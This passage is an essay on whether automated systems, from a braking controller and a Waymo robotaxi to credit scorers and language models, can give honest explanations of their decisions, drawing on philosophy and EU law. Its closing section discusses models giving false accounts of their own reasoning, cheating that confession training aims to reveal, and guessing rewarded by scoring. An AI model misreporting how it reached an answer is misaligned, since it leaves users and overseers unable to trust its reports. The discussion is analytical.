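1. **What the system sensed and did.** The car was travelling at 30 km/h. The camera's detector reported an obstacle at 14:32:07.12, when the pedestrian was 12 metres ahead, and the radar's detector did so at 14:32:07.17. The controller commanded full braking at 14:32:07.20. The car came to a halt at 14:32:08.9, about 4 metres short of him.
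2. **Reasoning.** No reasoning step ran. The controller brakes if either detector reports an obstacle, and it uses no other information.
3. **Replays.** We ran the system on 200 copies of the recording for each change in the table below, adding fresh sensor noise each time. We did not test rain, darkness, children or groups of people.
4. **Training.** Engineers wrote the braking rule by hand. They trained the detectors on recordings in which people had marked every object in the lane or within half a metre of it.
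5. **Justification, written afterwards by our safety staff.** Braking was right because a person so close to the lane could have stepped into it, and no car was following closely. The controller did not use this reason. It has no information about the traffic behind.

| Change to the recording | Replays in which the car braked (of 200) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Pedestrian erased from the camera images only | 200 |
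| Pedestrian erased from the radar data only | 200 |
| Pedestrian erased from both | 3 |
| Pedestrian turned to face away from the road | 200 |
| Pedestrian replaced by a litter bin | 197 |
| Pedestrian moved two metres back from the kerb | 9 |

The passenger doesn't need all of this. A truthful answer no longer than the assistant's would be: "The car brakes for anything it detects in the lane or right beside it. It detected a man at the kerb, and without him it would almost certainly have driven on. It didn't predict what he would do."

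### What supports each part

The first part comes from time-stamped logs, which also have to show that the software was in control. Investigators can't assume that it was, as the openpilot crashes demonstrate.

The second part depends on how the engineers built the system. Anyone can read our controller's rule, so the report can state flatly that no reasoning took place. For a large network, developers could truthfully say only that it produced no written reasoning. They should also say whether they looked for an internal plan, since the Sokoban network had a plan without writing anything.

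Interventions support the third part, but the choice of interventions matters. Someone who only erased the pedestrian from one sensor at a time would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had nothing to do with the braking. The edits also need checking. If the three stops on an apparently empty road happened because the editing program left a smudge, they show only how the system responds to the smudge.

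Even 200 stops out of 200 don't prove that the car always brakes. If it would drive on in a share *p* of such replays, the chance of seeing it brake in all 200 is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. So the replays can't exclude a failure rate of around one in seventy. The list of untested conditions is probably more important, because no number of daytime replays can show what the car does at night.

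Training records support the fourth part. The people who marked the recordings included everything within half a metre of the lane, which explains why the car stops for someone standing on the pavement. To confirm this, the engineers could retrain the detectors with a narrower margin and see whether the car still stops.

The justification depends on facts about the road and on a standard of good driving, so someone could write it without knowing anything about the controller. The report needs to label it as a justification, because otherwise readers will assume that "a person so close to the lane could have stepped into it" describes what the controller computed.

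### A real collision

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. In an account published within days, Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as he or she began to emerge, and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

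The statements about detection and braking belong in the first part of an honest report because they explain why the impact was slow, although an investigator would also want times and distances. The comparison with a human driver is a justification of what the car did, not an explanation. It is a serious justification, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

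The account also leaves out why the car was driving at 17 mph beside a double-parked SUV outside a school. If the comparison gave the human driver the same starting speed, it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school and the time of day. Waymo could help answer this by replaying the scene without the school, the parked SUV or the other children and reporting whether the car would have approached any faster. If it wouldn't have, nothing about the school had made it slow down.

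### Are people any better?

Some philosophers would consider this too much to ask. People often don't know what caused their decisions and make up sensible reasons afterwards. Because we usually accept those reasons, they think it would be unfair to demand more of machines. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. He attributes versions of it to Cameron Buckner and to Zerilli, who proposes that explanations of automated decisions should predict behaviour at least as well as the explanations human officials give.

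Peters replies that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, though that may not have been the real cause. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She therefore has a motive to make experience count from now on, which makes her explanation truer over time.

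He supports this with later versions of the choice-blindness experiments. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. In another experiment, researchers tricked people into believing they had taken the opposite side on a political question. Many still leaned towards the new side a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Peters points out that a program explaining a separate decision-making model has no such effect on the model. If the explanation cites the wrong factor, it will stay wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it.

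This is a good reason to trust a recruiter's account of how she will decide in future, but it doesn't help much with an accident report, which is about one past event. Peters accepts that a commitment can't change what caused an earlier decision. The experiments also give only mixed support to human reason-giving, since participants became consistent by adopting views they had been tricked into defending. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour.

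Peters's second argument is about where fast decisions come from. A doctor may not understand her intuitions now, but she often acquired them by learning and practising rules that her profession had examined. If so, the habit had good reasons behind it, even if she has forgotten them. A network that finds its own correlations has no such history. The contrast is less sharp for a policy that imitates expert drivers, because the drivers may have had reasons for forming the habits it copies. But it copies the habits without the reasons behind them, and it can copy bad habits just as easily. Peters also mentions a different reply by Jocelyn Maclure, who points out that institutions check human decisions through professional norms and other people's scrutiny, which can make up for individuals' poor self-knowledge.

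A simpler objection to the equal opacity argument is that a company can replay its policy's decision 200 times in an afternoon, but nobody can replay the driver's swerve. We can excuse her for not knowing what caused it, but a company that could have found out doesn't have the same excuse. The assistant's answer also fails by Zerilli's own standard, because it wrongly predicts that the car would have ignored a man who was facing away.

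### The bait and switch

Babic and Cohen (2023) call explanations added after a decision "insincere-by-design." They describe the practice as a bait and switch, because people ask for the reason behind the decision and receive something else.

They have in mind methods such as LIME. Suppose a bank's network refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour for applicants similar to Steve, and the bank tells him how much his income and debts counted in that model. The simpler model is linear and the network is not, so the two match closely only for applicants like Steve. Stacey, whose circumstances are different, would get different weights for the same factors, although the same network decided both cases.

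In a 2025 review of the article for Jotwell, Nicholson Price picks out three harms. Someone who learns only a plausible reason doesn't know what to change before applying again. People who compare their explanations may find contradictions and lose trust in the whole system. And nobody can use such an explanation to check whether the real rule was racist or sexist. Price adds that chatbots have the same problem, since users can ask one why it gave an answer but may not be able to trust the reply.

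These are strong objections to presenting a simplified model as the reason for a decision. They apply less to replays, which rerun the actual policy on altered inputs. If the bank reran its own network with Steve's income raised by 10% and the network approved the loan, the bank could truthfully tell him so, even if nobody understood how the network works. He would still need to know that the result holds only if nothing else about him changes.

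### Justifying the decision instead

Perhaps we should stop asking for the true causes of a decision when we can't find them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification rather than an explanation. Explanations are supposed to give motivating reasons, but usually don't. A justification only has to give normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of the decision, and people can supply these without examining the network's inner workings.

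Their main analogy is with an appeals court. The appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She doesn't try to find out what actually motivated the trial judge, who may favor the police. They also point out that people trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because it has gone through trials and regulatory review that they trust. Conversely, people may understand a system and still not trust it. For example, a fully transparent algorithm for allocating organs could openly reduce the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car.

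Taylor (2023) similarly argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people want explanations for reasons that require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends evaluating the systems' outcomes instead.

A justification written after a decision can still be honest, because it isn't presented as a description of what caused the decision. It also addresses what many people care about most. The parents in Santa Monica may want to know whether a car should pass a school at 17 mph more than they want to know which camera pixels influenced its decision.

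But Babic and colleagues' own examples suggest that justification can't entirely replace causal explanation. They imagine a queue of 100 patients for kidneys in which the 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, all come before the 50 Black patients, who are young and healthy. One of the Black patients, Tom, is in position 57. This order seems hard to justify. Yet they allow that someone might defend it if every place had been decided by a fair coin toss, although they think a lottery would normally be a wrong way to allocate organs. Since the list of names is the same in both cases, Tom has to know how it was produced to find out whether that defence is available.

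They also concede that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A policy can have something like a bribe in its history, as with the driving policy that learned to brake when a dashboard light came on. On a recorded drive, its braking for a pedestrian would be easy to justify, because a careful driver would have braked too. That justification would be sound, but the policy would still be unfit to drive because it relies on the light.

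Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a model only if it is both reliable and justifiable, and thorough testing might have caught the dashboard light. But engineers can test only the conditions they think of, and they can use the cause of one braking event to work out which others to try. An honest report therefore needs both the replays and the justification, in separate parts.

### What the law requires

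European law gives some people a right to a causal explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score it gave her showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

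The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court ruled that, under this rule, the company must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the result she received differs from the one the operator used, the explanation must cover the difference.

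The words "actually applied" exclude an account that is merely plausible. They also seem to exclude one that only justifies the decision, since a company could show that refusing her was reasonable without revealing how it had treated her data. The Court added that a company has this duty even if its system is complex. But the company can't meet it by handing over a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough.

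According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how. For cases like this one, the Court suggested telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. In effect, the Court accepts an intervention of the kind described in the third part of our report. Such an explanation can be behaviourally faithful without describing the mechanism, and it may be as much as a customer can use.

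It is less clear how she could check it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her see whether the rule treated people as the company claimed. The Court of Justice didn't require this. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

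A second right comes from Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The text doesn't mention how the system reached its output, so in that respect it is less demanding than the Court's reading of the GDPR, but it is broader in that a person may have made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

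Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, but the list of postponed provisions doesn't include Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

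In practice, people may have to argue for the right to an explanation until the end of 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could also cite a transitional provision that applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Courts would have to decide whether either argument defeats a request for an explanation.

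Neither right would normally help the passenger in our car or the family in Santa Monica, even if they lived in Europe. The GDPR right concerns decisions made by processing someone's personal data, and Article 86 covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not driving. But a network that scores a loan application in one forward pass also makes a fast decision, so the Court's test already applies to some of the systems in this debate.

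### What developers ask of their models

A language model that explains its own answer raises a further problem, because the system writing the report may lack information about what caused the answer. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to lie about itself or its reasoning, and to be open about how confident it is. Anthropic also asks that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour.

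A rule against lying doesn't cover the most common failure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, there was no sign that it was hiding a different method. The rule about confidence is more useful here. A model that followed it might answer, "The usual way to get 95 is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. I can't tell whether I did it that way." This gives the user a clearly labelled justification and makes clear that the cause is unknown.

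Developers would probably have to train models to answer like this. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a related method. After answering, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards the report only for honesty. Admitting in the report that it cheated doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. This can reveal misconduct that the model is able to recognise. But a model can't confess that its account of its own arithmetic is false if nothing in the network indicates that it is.

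To get a model to admit ignorance, developers could change how they score its explanations. Suppose a correct explanation earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong one loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, explaining earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, the model does better to explain itself only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With *k* = 0, it should always produce an explanation, however doubtful. Kalai and colleagues made the same point about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), arguing that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

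Self-explanations are harder to score than facts because the scorer has to know what caused the model's answer. Human raters would reward the schoolbook account of addition, whether or not the model added that way. Developers would need cases where researchers have found the real cause by intervention, such as a model's sum of 36 and 59. They would then have to test whether a model that had learned to say "I don't know" about how it adds also said it about decisions nobody had traced.
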